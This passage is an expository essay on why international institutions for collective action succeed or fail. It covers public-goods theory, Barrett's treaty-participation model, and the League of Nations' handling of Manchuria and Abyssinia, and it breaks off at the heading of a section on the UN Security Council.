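# Why international institutions for global collective action succeed or fail: the League of Nations, the United Nations and the Montreal Protocol compared

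## Why states fail to provide what all of them want

International institutions for collective action are treaties and organisations through which states try to obtain things that no state can secure alone, such as peace or an intact ozone layer. Their record is uneven. The governments that founded the League of Nations in 1919 promised to protect one another against aggression, but they did not stop Japan from seizing Manchuria in 1931 or Italy from invading Ethiopia in 1935. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments promised to cut their output of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and they kept that promise. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the protocol, every member of the United Nations later ratified it, and developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the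 rest of the world by 2010.

The League, which lasted from 1920 to 1946, rested on collective security, an arrangement in which all members promise to act together against any state that attacks one of them. The United Nations took over that aim in 1945 and gave the decision to act to a Security Council in which five permanent members hold a veto. The Montreal Protocol deals only with ozone-destroying chemicals. The three differ in subject as well as in design, so comparing them is not enough to show that narrow treaties work better than broad ones. The Protocol may have succeeded because it was narrow, because it had means of enforcement, or because its problem was easier. The climate treaties (the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015) and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 help to separate these explanations, since they too are narrow and their results differ.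 The answer matters for proposals to coordinate states on advanced AI, although whether AI fits the models that follow is a separate question.

### Public goods and free riding

Peace and the ozone layer are both, at least roughly, public goods, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying them and one person's enjoyment does not reduce another's. The economist Scott Barrett illustrates the idea with star-gazing in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from anyone else's, and if a town dims its lights, everybody nearby sees more, including those who left their own lights on.

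A state that contributes nothing to protecting the ozone layer benefits from it as much as a state that contributes, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a public good without helping to provide it. When every state reasons this way, the result is a collective-action problem, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest do not automatically act on it, and that large groups do worse than small ones because each member of a large group receives only a small share of the benefit its own effort produces.

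Within a country, the government solves the problem by force. It taxes people to pay for an army, and in some countries it also conscripts them. Nobody can compel states in the same way. The United Nations cannot tax them, and they choose whether to join it or any treaty. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that states find it in their own interest to join and comply. Barrett does not conclude that a world government would do better. Peoples want different things, and such a government would have to favour some over others.

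Public goods also differ in how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had taken the supply of a public good to be the sum of all contributions, when in some cases the smallest contribution determines the supply and in others the largest does. Todd Sandler has sorted regional public goods similarly, and Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) extends the scheme to five types. The table condenses Barrett's own, which Grace (2016) reproduces in *Friendly AI as a global public good*.

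| Type of good | What supply depends on | Example | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally |
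| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | A ban on nuclear tests | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No, though enough countries must take part |

Coordination is the easy case. It required no treaty or threat when Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 to match Spain, or when Sweden did the same in 1967 to match its neighbours.

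Barrett's table ranks weakest-link and single-best-effort goods in nearly the opposite order to Hirshleifer's results. Hirshleifer showed that underprovision is milder than usual when the weakest link determines supply and worse when the best shot does. The laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed that order. Much of the difference probably comes from how unequal the players are. When equal players need only one supplier, each has a reason to wait for another to act. Among states, one may gain so much that it supplies the good regardless. For example, an American charity paid for the research behind both polio vaccines to protect Americans, and the whole world now uses them. A weakest-link good fails if a single government lacks the means or the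 will to contribute, which is a serious risk with some two hundred governments.

The label "global public good" is also easily stretched too far. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett treats human rights as a global public good because people elsewhere suffer when they learn of abuses. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) objects in a review of the book that, by this reasoning, hiding a massacre would do as well as preventing it, and might cost less. He wants to distinguish what people want from what a moral theory holds to be desirable. The distinction matters for the League because an aggressor does not want the peace that collective security would supply, so peace is a public good only among the states that want it.

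### What a state would do if it trusted the others

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all cooperated. A state would therefore break its word even if it were certain that the others would keep theirs. In an assurance game, each state prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to do so, and it holds back only because it doubts that they will.

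States can face different strategic games over the same treaty subject. Barrett's chapter for the Task Force illustrates this with disease eradication. Suppose every country but one has eliminated a disease. If the last country would gain enough from eliminating it too, chiefly because it could then stop vaccinating, it will do so, and eradication is an assurance game. If the gain would not cover its costs, it will not eliminate the disease, and the world faces a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disease and the vaccine are the same in both cases.

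The remedies differ too. States that doubt their partners can be reassured by information, such as inspections and published figures, or by a rule that nobody has to act until enough others have committed themselves. These measures help little against a state that prefers to cheat on partners it trusts, since more information only confirms that it can cheat. Such a state needs different incentives. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, criticizes scholars for confusing the two problems. They notice that many international problems depend on coordination and conclude that cooperation in general is not much of a challenge. Real problems can also involve both difficulties. Barrett observes in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that countries are tempted to free ride on climate agreements and may also be unwilling to cut emissions without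 assurance that others will.

### A treaty among 100 states

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) uses a model simple enough to work by hand to show how far voluntary agreement can get when the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma. The figures here are illustrative and don't describe a real pollutant.

Suppose there are 100 identical states. Cutting pollution costs a state 1 and gives every state, itself included, 0.3. If *z* states cut, each of them ends up with 0.3*z* − 1, and each of the others ends up with 0.3*z*. Whatever the others do, a state loses 0.7 by cutting, because it pays 1 and gets back only 0.3. So no state cuts and each gets 0, although each would get 0.3 × 100 − 1 = 29 if all 100 cut.

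If the states can negotiate a treaty, each first decides whether to join. The members then choose together whether to cut, based on what is best for them as a group, and the outsiders decide separately. Barrett assumes that members always carry out what they have agreed. Outsiders never cut, for the reason just given. If there are *k* members and all of them cut, each gets 0.3*k* − 1, which is positive only when *k* is greater than 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Three members would each lose 0.1 by cutting, so they would agree not to, whereas four would each gain 0.2 and would agree to cut.

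The treaty also stops growing at four members. It is stable at that size because no state gains by leaving or joining. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting, and the state that left gets nothing instead of 0.2. A fifth state would get 0.5 by joining, but it already gets 1.2 outside, because it receives 0.3 from each of the four members' cuts without making any itself.

The four members gain a total of 0.8 and the 96 outsiders 115.2, which makes 116 in all. Full cooperation would have yielded 2,900. The only stable treaty therefore delivers 4% of the possible gain, and nearly all of that goes to states that made no cuts. Every state would rather be an outsider, although each would join if the membership fell to three. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides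 on a later paper of Barrett's, gives the general formula for the total gain as *k*(*bN* − 1), where *k* is the number of members, *N* the number of states and *b* the benefit that each cut brings to each state, with the cost of a cut set at 1. In this example, that is 4 × 29 = 116.

Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, a rule that the treaty binds nobody until enough states, or states with a large enough share of the activity, have joined. The clause deters free riding only if the other states would really abandon the treaty when too few join. Suppose the drafters require all 100 states to join and one holds out. The other 99 would each give up 28.7 by abandoning the treaty, so they would amend the clause instead, and the holdout can work this out in advance. A minimum of four is believable because three members would have no reason to carry on. Barrett notes that most treaties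 end up with more members than their clause requires, and he suspects that the clause usually helps states to coordinate and does little to deter free riding.

The number four comes from the ratio of cost to benefit. Keep the cost at 1, make each cut less valuable, and the stable treaty grows:

| Benefit to every state from one cut | Members of the stable treaty | Gain to each state if all 100 cut | Share of the possible gain achieved |
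|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 29 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 34 | 2 | 34% |
| 0.011 | 91 | 0.1 | 91% |

In Barrett's extreme case, a contribution costs a country 149 and gives each of 150 countries a benefit of 1. All 150 join, and each comes out ahead by only 1. More generally, states in the model can sustain nearly universal cooperation only where they gain little by it. This is a reason to be cautious about treating wide membership as a sign of success, since one would expect many parties when little is at stake.

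The direction of this result looks more reliable than the figure of 4%. Barrett acknowledges that real countries are far from identical and that he says little about partial cooperation. People in experiments also contribute more than such models predict, which is the observation Harrison and Hirshleifer start from. The Bochum slides point to "conditional cooperators", people who give if others give. But governments answer to voters and treasuries and may behave differently from laboratory volunteers.

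### Ways out

States deal with one another for decades, so a state that cheats now can lose by it later. Suppose the 100 states agree to end cooperation for good after a single defection. A state that defects gets 29.7 once, from the other 99, and then nothing, instead of 29 every year. If states care enough about the future, this threat keeps all of them cooperating, and in theory it works for any number of states.

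Barrett objects that the injured states would rather forgive than punish. Under a milder rule, the cheat makes amends by cutting alone for a while as the others pause. Each of the 99 others gets 0.3 during the pause but would get 29 by resuming cooperation at once, so they resume and the punishment never happens. With only four such states, each gets 0.3 from the pause and 0.2 from resuming, so the threat is credible. With five, resuming gives each 0.5, and the threat fails. Even with repetition, the limit is therefore still four states. In his Task Force chapter, Barrett cites the Kyoto Protocol, which other countries were willing to implement even after the United States had declined to join.

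The four members could also pay a fifth state to join. Its cut would be worth 1.2 to them together, and it would ask for 0.7 to offset its loss from joining, so everyone involved would gain. But a five-member treaty can continue after one member leaves, and a paying member that leaves raises its net benefit from 0.325 to 1.2, so sooner or later one will. Barrett's 2000 article concludes that, in general, side payments alone have virtually no effect on what a treaty can sustain when enforcement is the obstacle. They do more where countries differ, as when rich states care about a problem and poor ones have other priorities. The rich can then pay the poor to cooperate, although someone still has to ensure that the rich pay.

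Trade offers a better means of pressure because it takes place between pairs of countries. A government can close its market to a single offender, but it cannot withhold a cleaner atmosphere from a single country. Treaty-makers can use this pressure through a non-party trade restriction, a ban or limit on trade in specified goods with states that have not joined. In the 100-state example, states that stayed outside would lose trade, and they would lose more as more states joined. Beyond some number of members, the tipping point, every state still outside would be better off joining. States would still face a prisoner's dilemma over pollution, but the decision to join would become a coordination problem.

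Cooperation is easier when a problem depends on only a few states. The United States and Canada share the Great Lakes, and if either stops cleaning them up, the other can stop too, a threat that is painful and believable. Neighbours also meet more often than distant states do. Even when many states are involved, one that gains more from a good than its whole cost may supply it alone. Where no single state gains that much, a handful may share the cost, as European governments did in 1953 when they signed the treaty establishing CERN, the nuclear research organisation.

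In *International Public Goods without International Government* (1986), Charles Kindleberger extended the argument about large beneficiaries to the case of a single leading country. He held that a stable world economy is a public good, and that one country has to take charge and accept the cost of providing it. Scholars who built on his work cited Britain in the decades before 1900 and the United States around 1950, each the dominant power during a period of unusually open trade. Two cases are weak support for a theory, and critics reply that a small group of states might lead together. In the 100-state example, a leader is a state that gains more than 1 from its own cut. It will cut regardless of what the others do, but only as much as suits itself, and it may stop when its circumstances change.

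Occasionally states can avoid having to share a resource by dividing it among themselves. Iceland extended its fishing limits from three miles to four, then to twelve in 1958, fifty in 1972 and two hundred in 1975. Other states eventually recognised the claim, which let Iceland keep foreign boats out and manage the stock itself. Most of the world's commercial fisheries have come under national control in this way, but states cannot divide up the ozone layer.

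### Joining, obeying and achieving something

Three properties of a treaty are easy to confuse. Participation is how many states join, compliance is whether they do what they promised, and depth is how far the promise goes beyond what they would have done anyway. A treaty in which all 100 states promised to go on polluting as before would have perfect participation and compliance but no depth.

Scholars have long disagreed about how much treaties depend on enforcement. In the 1990s, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that states mostly keep their treaties, although treaties seldom provide for sanctions and sanctions seldom work when used. They attributed this to a norm of compliance. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states comply because they promise so little, and that they avoid deeper commitments because they are unwilling to take on the burden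 of enforcing them.

Barrett's model accepts the Chayeses' premise that states keep their word. Every member in the 100-state example does so, and the treaty still delivers only 4%, because no norm obliges states to sign, even if they may feel bound to honour what they have signed. Conversely, a treaty that can deter states from leaving should easily deter them from cheating, since the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as though it had left. That argument holds neatly in a model where states either cut emissions or do not, but for actual climate agreements Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, insists on enforcing both participation and compliance. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* adds that states which have accepted deep commitments must have a reason to remain.

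Calling an institution successful may therefore mean that states obeyed its rules, that it changed their behaviour, or that it made the problem smaller than it would otherwise have been. States can obey the rules without the problem becoming any smaller. When SARS, a new and dangerous respiratory disease, broke out in China in 2002, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret without breaking those rules, and once the disease crossed the border, it spread around the world within weeks.

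The last of the three measures matters most and is the hardest to apply, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the institution. This is difficult even for the Montreal Protocol. Barrett argues that a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals was worth so much to industrial countries, compared with its cost, that each would have wanted one even if no other country followed. If he is right, part of the fall in CFCs would have happened without any treaty, and the Protocol caused only the rest.

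## The League of Nations and the promise to resist aggression

Members of an alliance prepare against a known enemy. Collective security is more demanding because members do not know in advance who the aggressor will be, and it may be one of them. Each promises to help any victim against any attacker, even if it has no stake in the victim's territory or values the attacker's friendship. Governments that believe this promise hold back from attacking, so nobody has to keep it. But if a government doubts the promise and attacks, the members must impose sanctions or go to war, and each would prefer that the others bear the burden.

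### What the Covenant required

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, took effect on 10 January 1920 as the first part of the peace treaty with Germany. Every member had one vote in the Assembly. The great powers sat permanently on a smaller Council, alongside members that the Assembly elected. Article 5 made unanimity the general rule in both bodies, so a single state could block most decisions.

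In Article 8, the members accepted that peace required them to cut their armaments to the lowest level consistent with their safety, and asked the Council to plan the reductions. In Article 10, as reproduced in crimeofaggression.info's *Covenant of the League of Nations, excerpts related to aggression (1919)* (2013), they promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence, but the Council would only "advise" on how to do so. Article 11 declared any war or threat of war a concern of the whole League.

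Articles 12 to 15 required members to take any serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, and to wait three months after the ruling or report before going to war. If the Council agreed on a report unanimously, not counting the parties to the dispute, no member could make war on a party that complied with it. If the Council was divided, the parties regained their freedom to act. The Covenant therefore left some wars legal, a gap that the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 tried to close.

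Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant's procedure for settling disputes committed an act of war against all the others. They promised to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it at once. The commitment to military action was weaker, since the Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute.

Governments began to loosen Article 16 almost as soon as it took effect. Taylor described the debates in *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, published in an American law review in the mid-1920s. The Scandinavian states wanted exemptions for countries that a blockade would endanger. Sweden pointed out that a great power under blockade might occupy a small neighbour to protect its own trade. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia thought only the Council could decide whether a member had broken the Covenant, whereas the Dutch and British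 delegates wanted each state to judge for itself.

The Dutch and British view prevailed. In October 1921, the Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions on how to apply the article. Each member would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, and so whether it had a duty to act. The Council would recommend a joint plan and a starting date, but some states could postpone sanctions if this helped the common plan or reduced their losses. The members still acknowledged that neglecting their duties would break the treaty.

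Beneš observed in 1924 that a state could escape its obligations by ignoring the Council's recommendation or by counting on the Council failing to reach unanimity. The Geneva Protocol, a proposed addition to the Covenant, would have closed both loopholes by making members' duty to apply sanctions follow directly from the Council's decision. Britain refused to ratify it. Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, told the Council in March 1925 that it was unwise to add to members' liabilities while certain great states remained outside the League. Britain also had the most to lose from a stricter rule, because its fleet would have carried most of the burden of any naval blockade.

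### Who belonged

The United States was the most important absentee, although its president, Woodrow Wilson, had done more than anyone to create the League. Republican senators led by Henry Cabot Lodge feared that Article 10 would commit the country to wars that Congress had not approved. They proposed reservations, including one under which the United States would have no obligation under the article unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson told Democrats to vote against the treaty in that form. On 19 November 1919, the Senate rejected the treaty with reservations by 55 votes to 39 and without them by 53 to 38. On 19 March 1920, senators voted 49 to 35 for a version with reservations, seven votes short of the required two-thirds majority. In October 1921, the League's members reserved for themselves much of the discretion over sanctions that Lodge had wanted for the United States.

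Sixty-three states belonged to the League at some point. The table gives the dates for the seven great powers, taken mainly from the US State Department's edition of the treaty, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

| State | Membership | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Never joined | The Senate did not approve the treaty |
| Britain | 1920–46 | Remained until the League dissolved |
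| France | 1920–46 | Remained; the Free French disowned the Vichy government's notice of withdrawal |
| Italy | 1920–39 | Gave notice in December 1937 |
| Japan | 1920–35 | Gave notice in March 1933 |
| Germany | 1926–35 | Gave notice in October 1933 |
| Soviet Union | 1934–39 | The League expelled it for invading Finland |

The seven great powers were never all members of the League at once. Six were formally members from September 1934 to March 1935, but Japan and Germany had already announced that they were leaving. Leaving was simple because the Covenant required members only to give two years' notice and fulfil their existing obligations.

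### Disputes between small states

The League did best in its first decade, when the disputes involved small states. In 1921, it ruled on the Åland Islands, a part of Finland whose Swedish-speaking inhabitants wanted to join Sweden. The Council left the islands with Finland on condition that the islanders kept their language and autonomy and the islands remained unfortified, and Sweden reluctantly accepted. Later that year, Yugoslav troops crossed into Albania. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, asked the Council to consider measures under Article 16, and the troops withdrew. In October 1925, Greek forces entered Bulgaria after a shooting on the border. The Council told both sides to stop fighting, and Greece pulled back within days and later paid compensation.

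In the essay *The economic weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder counts Albania and Bulgaria as the two cases in which the threat of blockade worked as a deterrent. But *Revisiting Interwar Global Economic Governance*, a review of his book on the history of sanctions, notes that success seemed to depend on the target being a small state. When Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu in 1923, a conference of Allied ambassadors arranged the settlement without the League's Council, and Greece paid Italy.

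Britain and France could have blockaded Greece or Yugoslavia with little sacrifice, and neither target could have hit back. Their position was roughly that of the leader in the 100-state example, which contributes regardless of what the others do. These successes are therefore weak evidence that members would make sacrifices to stop a strong aggressor.

### Manchuria, 1931–33

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a stretch of Japanese-owned railway near Mukden in north-eastern China, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy Manchuria. China appealed to the League under Article 11, under which the parties to a dispute could vote. In October, thirteen members of the Council voted to ask Japan to withdraw by a fixed date, but Japan's vote against was enough to deprive the resolution of legal force. In December, with Japan's consent, the Council agreed to send a commission of inquiry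 led by a British peer, the Earl of Lytton.

The commission's report appeared in October 1932. By then Japan had set up a state called Manchukuo in Manchuria and recognised it. The commission rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, found that Manchukuo had not arisen from a genuine independence movement, and proposed an autonomous Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty.

China had meanwhile moved the dispute to Article 15, under which the parties' votes did not count. On 24 February 1933, the Assembly adopted a resolution based on the Lytton report by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. It also set up a committee to coordinate members' refusal to recognise Manchukuo. In March, Japan gave notice that it would leave the League, complaining of the Assembly's "gross errors".

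The Assembly imposed no sanctions. Governments could doubt that Article 16 applied because neither side had declared war, but they had stronger reasons to hold back. An embargo would have reduced their trade during the Depression. Britain could not safely confront the Japanese navy without American help, and the United States would go no further than refusing to recognise the conquest. The unanimity rule gave Japan time, but it does not explain the final outcome, because once Japan could no longer block a decision, the other members condemned it but still left it in possession of Manchuria.

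### Abyssinia, 1935–36

Collective security had a better chance of working in Ethiopia, which Europeans often called Abyssinia. Ethiopia had belonged to the League since 1923, and Italy, the attacker, was weaker and more exposed than Japan. Italy imported nearly all its fuel and had to supply its army through the Suez Canal, which Britain could close. Mulder estimates that Mussolini assembled nearly 390,000 troops in the neighbouring Italian colonies, with another 100,000 people in support.

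The invasion began on 3 October 1935. Within four days, Council members found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and sanctions came into force on 18 November. According to *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, a working paper by the Oxford economic historian Ristuccia, League members stopped selling arms to Italy and lending it money. They also banned imports of all Italian goods except gold and silver, and exports to Italy of certain war materials that came mainly from League members. Mulder counts 52 participating countries. Austria, Hungary and Switzerland were among the few members that opposed the measures.

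The sanctions mainly aimed to make the war unaffordable. A CIA review of Mulder's book contrasts two approaches, which British officials associated with the Admiralty and the Treasury. The Admiralty's approach was to blockade a country and cut off its imports, but many people considered it inhumane to deny food to civilians in peacetime. The Treasury's approach was to stop buying the country's exports, so that it would run down its reserves of gold and foreign currency and eventually be unable to pay for what it needed. This was bound to be slow, but governments expected the war to last more than a year and believed they could tighten the sanctions later.

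Members discussed adding coal, oil, pig iron and steel to the sanctions as early as 2 November, put off the decision, and dropped the idea in January 1936, arguing that it would probably not work. Italy could buy oil from the United States and coal from Germany, neither of which was taking part. Brandon University's *Collective failure* adds that governments left out oil because they feared an embargo would provoke Italy into attacking League members, and because France wanted to preserve its informal military alliance with Italy. When Anthony Eden, by then British foreign secretary, proposed oil sanctions again on 2 March, opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked him.

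Fear of war also ruled out closing the Suez Canal. The Admiralty believed that a blockade combined with closure of the canal would force Italy to give in. But Samuel Hoare, Eden's predecessor, and Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, had agreed before the invasion to avoid any step that risked war.

In December 1935, Hoare and Laval drew up a plan to end the war by giving Italy territory and economic control covering about two-thirds of Ethiopia. In return, Ethiopia would get a corridor to the sea. French newspapers published the plan, the British public was outraged, and Hoare resigned. The plan was abandoned, but it had shown what the League's two leading members would accept. The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*, another review of Mulder, describes British and French politicians as looking for new ways to press Italy while secretly reconciling themselves to partition.

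The sanctions hurt Italy. Its exports fell sharply, and the government asked women to give up their gold jewellery to be melted down for its reserves. But since 1934 the government had been building a system of import licences and exchange controls, which let it cut imports as export earnings fell. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* reports Mulder's view that the sanctions were stronger than historians have usually allowed. Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023) reports his finding that British officials later concluded Italy had escaped financial disaster because it kept access to essential commodities and won the war before its reserves ran out.

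Italian troops, who had used poison gas, entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936. The League's members decided in July to end the sanctions and lifted them on the 15th, after eight months.

### Would coal and oil have made the difference?

Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The remark comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter. Historians have often repeated the idea that oil sanctions would have forced Italy out, and Ristuccia tested it with Italian industrial and trade figures.

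Ristuccia calculated that Italy would normally have needed about 11.0 million tonnes of coal between November 1935 and June 1936, 6.4 million for industry and most of the rest for heating. Without League suppliers, it would still have had 8.6 million tonnes: 2.9 million in railway stocks, 1.0 million from its own mines and 4.7 million from Germany. Spread evenly, the 22% shortfall would have wrecked the economy, but a dictatorship could concentrate it on households and less important industries. Reducing non-industrial use by a third would have cut the shortfall to 0.9 million tonnes, and Mussolini had already banned new buildings, which saved coal in brick, cement and glass works. Ristuccia probably overstated the shortage, because he counted only the railway stocks and industry had stocks of its own.

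A committee of experts appointed by the League reported in February 1936 that an oil embargo on Italy would be effective if the United States kept its exports to Italy at their normal level before 1935. Otherwise, an embargo would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to obtain. Ristuccia estimated Italian demand for crude oil from monthly data for 1930 to 1935, then used the estimate to predict how a shortage would have affected Italy.

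His answer depended on what level of American crude exports counted as "normal". In the highest month since 1929, the United States had sent Italy about 11,400 tonnes. If it had sent that much every month, Italian industry could have continued almost undisturbed, provided the government doubled the price of oil relative to wages. At the monthly average for 1930 to 1935, about 2,000 tonnes, industrial output would have fallen by 80%. The working paper concluded that an embargo by the League alone would have failed.

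The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), reached a more favourable conclusion because Ristuccia extended the test beyond crude to fuel oil and the oil residues that Italian refineries processed. Italy was vulnerable to an embargo on those products, so the League could have succeeded if the United States had merely kept its sales of each product at peacetime levels. Instead, American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold, according to Brandon University. Neutrality legislation gave President Roosevelt no power to stop the shipments, and the Senate refused to grant him that power.

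Even an effective embargo could have worked only by putting pressure on Mussolini, because his army already had its fuel. The League's experts put Italian stocks at 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes or more and consumption in the war zone at 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. At the lowest estimate, the stocks would have lasted nearly two years, and the main campaign lasted seven months. The working paper therefore concludes that no measure short of force, except probably closing the canal, could have changed the military result. Trade figures cannot show whether Mussolini would have given up a war he was winning to spare Italian industry.

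### Who would pay for enforcement

A state that stopped trading with Italy bore the loss itself, while any reduction in the risk of future wars benefited everyone. Ristuccia, following the economist Bruno Frey, therefore describes sanctions as a public good among the states that impose them. Even a government that wants the aggressor punished may gain by selling it embargoed goods at a high price and buying its exports at a discount.

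The temptation to keep selling to an aggressor also grows as more states comply with sanctions, because scarcity raises the price. Between June and November 1935, the Italian price index for oil products rose by about 40%, which Ristuccia attributes largely to buyers and sellers expecting an embargo. The last state still supplying the aggressor therefore gains from the sanctions, whereas a treaty that bans trade with non-members penalises the last state to stay outside.

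Most members nevertheless carried out the sanctions they had agreed to, so participation and compliance, as defined earlier, were high. But the agreement lacked depth because members had left out the steps that might have stopped the war.

Those steps would have put most of the risk on Britain and France. If Britain had closed the canal, Italy would probably have struck first at the British fleet in the Mediterranean. France would have had to guard its Italian border with troops it wanted to keep facing Germany. Small states such as Belgium or Czechoslovakia, which might need the League's protection themselves, had much to gain from a successful precedent but no navy to help set one.

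Britain and France also wanted Italy's friendship. In 1935, Italy was a serious obstacle to German designs on Austria and the Balkans, and in April the three governments had met at Stresa to present a common front against Hitler. The League was also useful against Germany because its members might punish aggression collectively. Ristuccia argues that British and French diplomats did not see that they had to choose between Italy and the League, tried to keep both and lost both. The League could no longer keep the peace, and Italy moved to Germany's side.

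Part of the difficulty was that Britain wanted a firm promise of French naval help if Italy attacked the British fleet, and Laval gave one slowly and with conditions. More trust between the two governments might have made stronger sanctions possible, but both would still have hoped to avoid losing Italy's support, even if the other kept its word.

### Disarmament

The members' doubts about enforcement also undermined the promise in Article 8 to reduce armaments. States could safely keep smaller armies only if they expected others to defend them.

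The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932, after more than six years of preparation. The United States and the Soviet Union also took part. Germany, which the peace treaty had largely disarmed, demanded equal treatment. France would not reduce its military lead over Germany without a firm guarantee of help, and Britain and the United States would not give one. In December 1932, the main Western powers conceded the principle of German equality "in a system which would provide security for all nations", but they never agreed on such a system. Hitler came to power the following month. Germany left the conference in October 1933, complaining that the heavily armed states would not disarm, and the talks petered out in 1934.

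Economists have long treated the defence that an alliance provides as a public good. When some members arm, the others are safer and can spend less, so alliances tend to suffer from free riding. A little free riding would have been a sign that the League was succeeding, because members that trusted the common guarantee would have cut their own forces. *Why did the League of Nations fail?* (Eloranta, 2011) analysed the League as a potential military alliance and found that it did not function as a pure public-good alliance. Eloranta says this failure encouraged the arms race of the 1930s. He argues that contradictions in the League's design doomed it from the outset, since it neither gave its members adequate security nor achieved the disarmament that depended on that security. His result is consistent with the diplomatic record, but fear of Germany and Japan could have driven rearmament even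 under a better guarantee.

The great powers had also kept the League's disarmament staff weak. *The Administrative Anatomy of Failure* (Ikonomou, 2021) shows that between 1919 and 1925 the Disarmament Section had less autonomy than other parts of the League's administration and could do little except compile information. Its figures were too unreliable to serve as a basis for negotiation, and its publications raised public hopes that governments had no intention of meeting.

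### Rules, members or interests

Weak rules explain only part of the League's failure, and they were largely a result of what governments were unwilling to promise. Unanimity slowed the response to Japan, and the resolutions of 1921 made sanctions close to optional. But the US Senate would not accept Article 10 as it stood, and Britain turned down the Geneva Protocol, which would have made the rules stricter. Even under the existing rules, the Council identified the aggressor within days in 1935, and some fifty governments acted within weeks. Stricter rules would not have bound the United States or Germany, whose oil and coal mattered most.

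The League's missing members explain more of its failure to stop Italy. An oil embargo was close to a weakest-link good, since one large supplier could undo it, and the United States, which was such a supplier, had never joined. Ristuccia suspects that Britain and France could have brought the United States in if they had acted firmly themselves, but he calls this a personal opinion. Membership would not have guaranteed American help either. Britain and France were members, and they held back the measure most likely to stop Italy, even though that measure did not depend on American oil companies.

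In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian E. H. Carr attacked the belief that all states share an interest in peace. He argued that countries satisfied with their position present the defence of that position as the common good, while dissatisfied countries have no reason to agree. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95), the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued more generally that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on whether states fight. He argued that collective security requires states to put the general interest before their own and to trust one another when a mistake could be fatal.

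Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They agreed that states pursue their interests and that power shapes institutions, but argued that institutions can still change what states do by supplying information, making negotiation easier and making promises more credible. If institutions made no difference, it would be hard to explain why governments put so much effort into them. Keohane and Martin defended institutions in general, while Charles and Clifford Kupchan made the case for collective security in the same journal issue.

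The Abyssinian crisis gives each side some support. The League probably changed behaviour. In the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll whose results appeared in June 1935, millions of British voters backed the Covenant, and Ristuccia credits the poll with strengthening the ministers who wanted a harder line on Italy. It is also difficult to imagine so many states imposing sanctions over Ethiopia without the League. But the sanctions went only as far as the leading powers' other interests allowed, as Mearsheimer would expect. The mechanisms that Keohane and Martin describe are best suited to states that hesitate because they doubt one another, whereas Britain and France also had those other interests to protect.

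Other historians question whether failed cooperation is the right description. Maiolo and Robson argue that the League's overriding purpose was to secure control of the world's resources, weapons and populations for the powers that ran it. The willingness to partition Ethiopia fits this reading, but the sanctions fit it less well, since those powers lost trade and a useful partner by imposing them. In *Back to the League of Nations* (2007), quoted at length on Legal History Blog, Susan Pedersen proposes asking what the League did over its lifetime instead of why it failed. She points to its efforts to keep the peace, its part in the transition from empires to sovereign states, and its regulation of cross-border problems such as disease and drugs. Governments did this work under the same Covenant that contained the promise to resist aggression, and it had a lasting influence on later institutions.

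Mulder argues that the League's real failure was neglecting Ethiopia's own defence. John Maynard Keynes argued at the time that large-scale financial support would "revolutionise" that defence. One rich state could have supplied the money without fifty governments acting together or the United States restraining its oil companies, but none did.

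## The United Nations Security Council and peacekeeping

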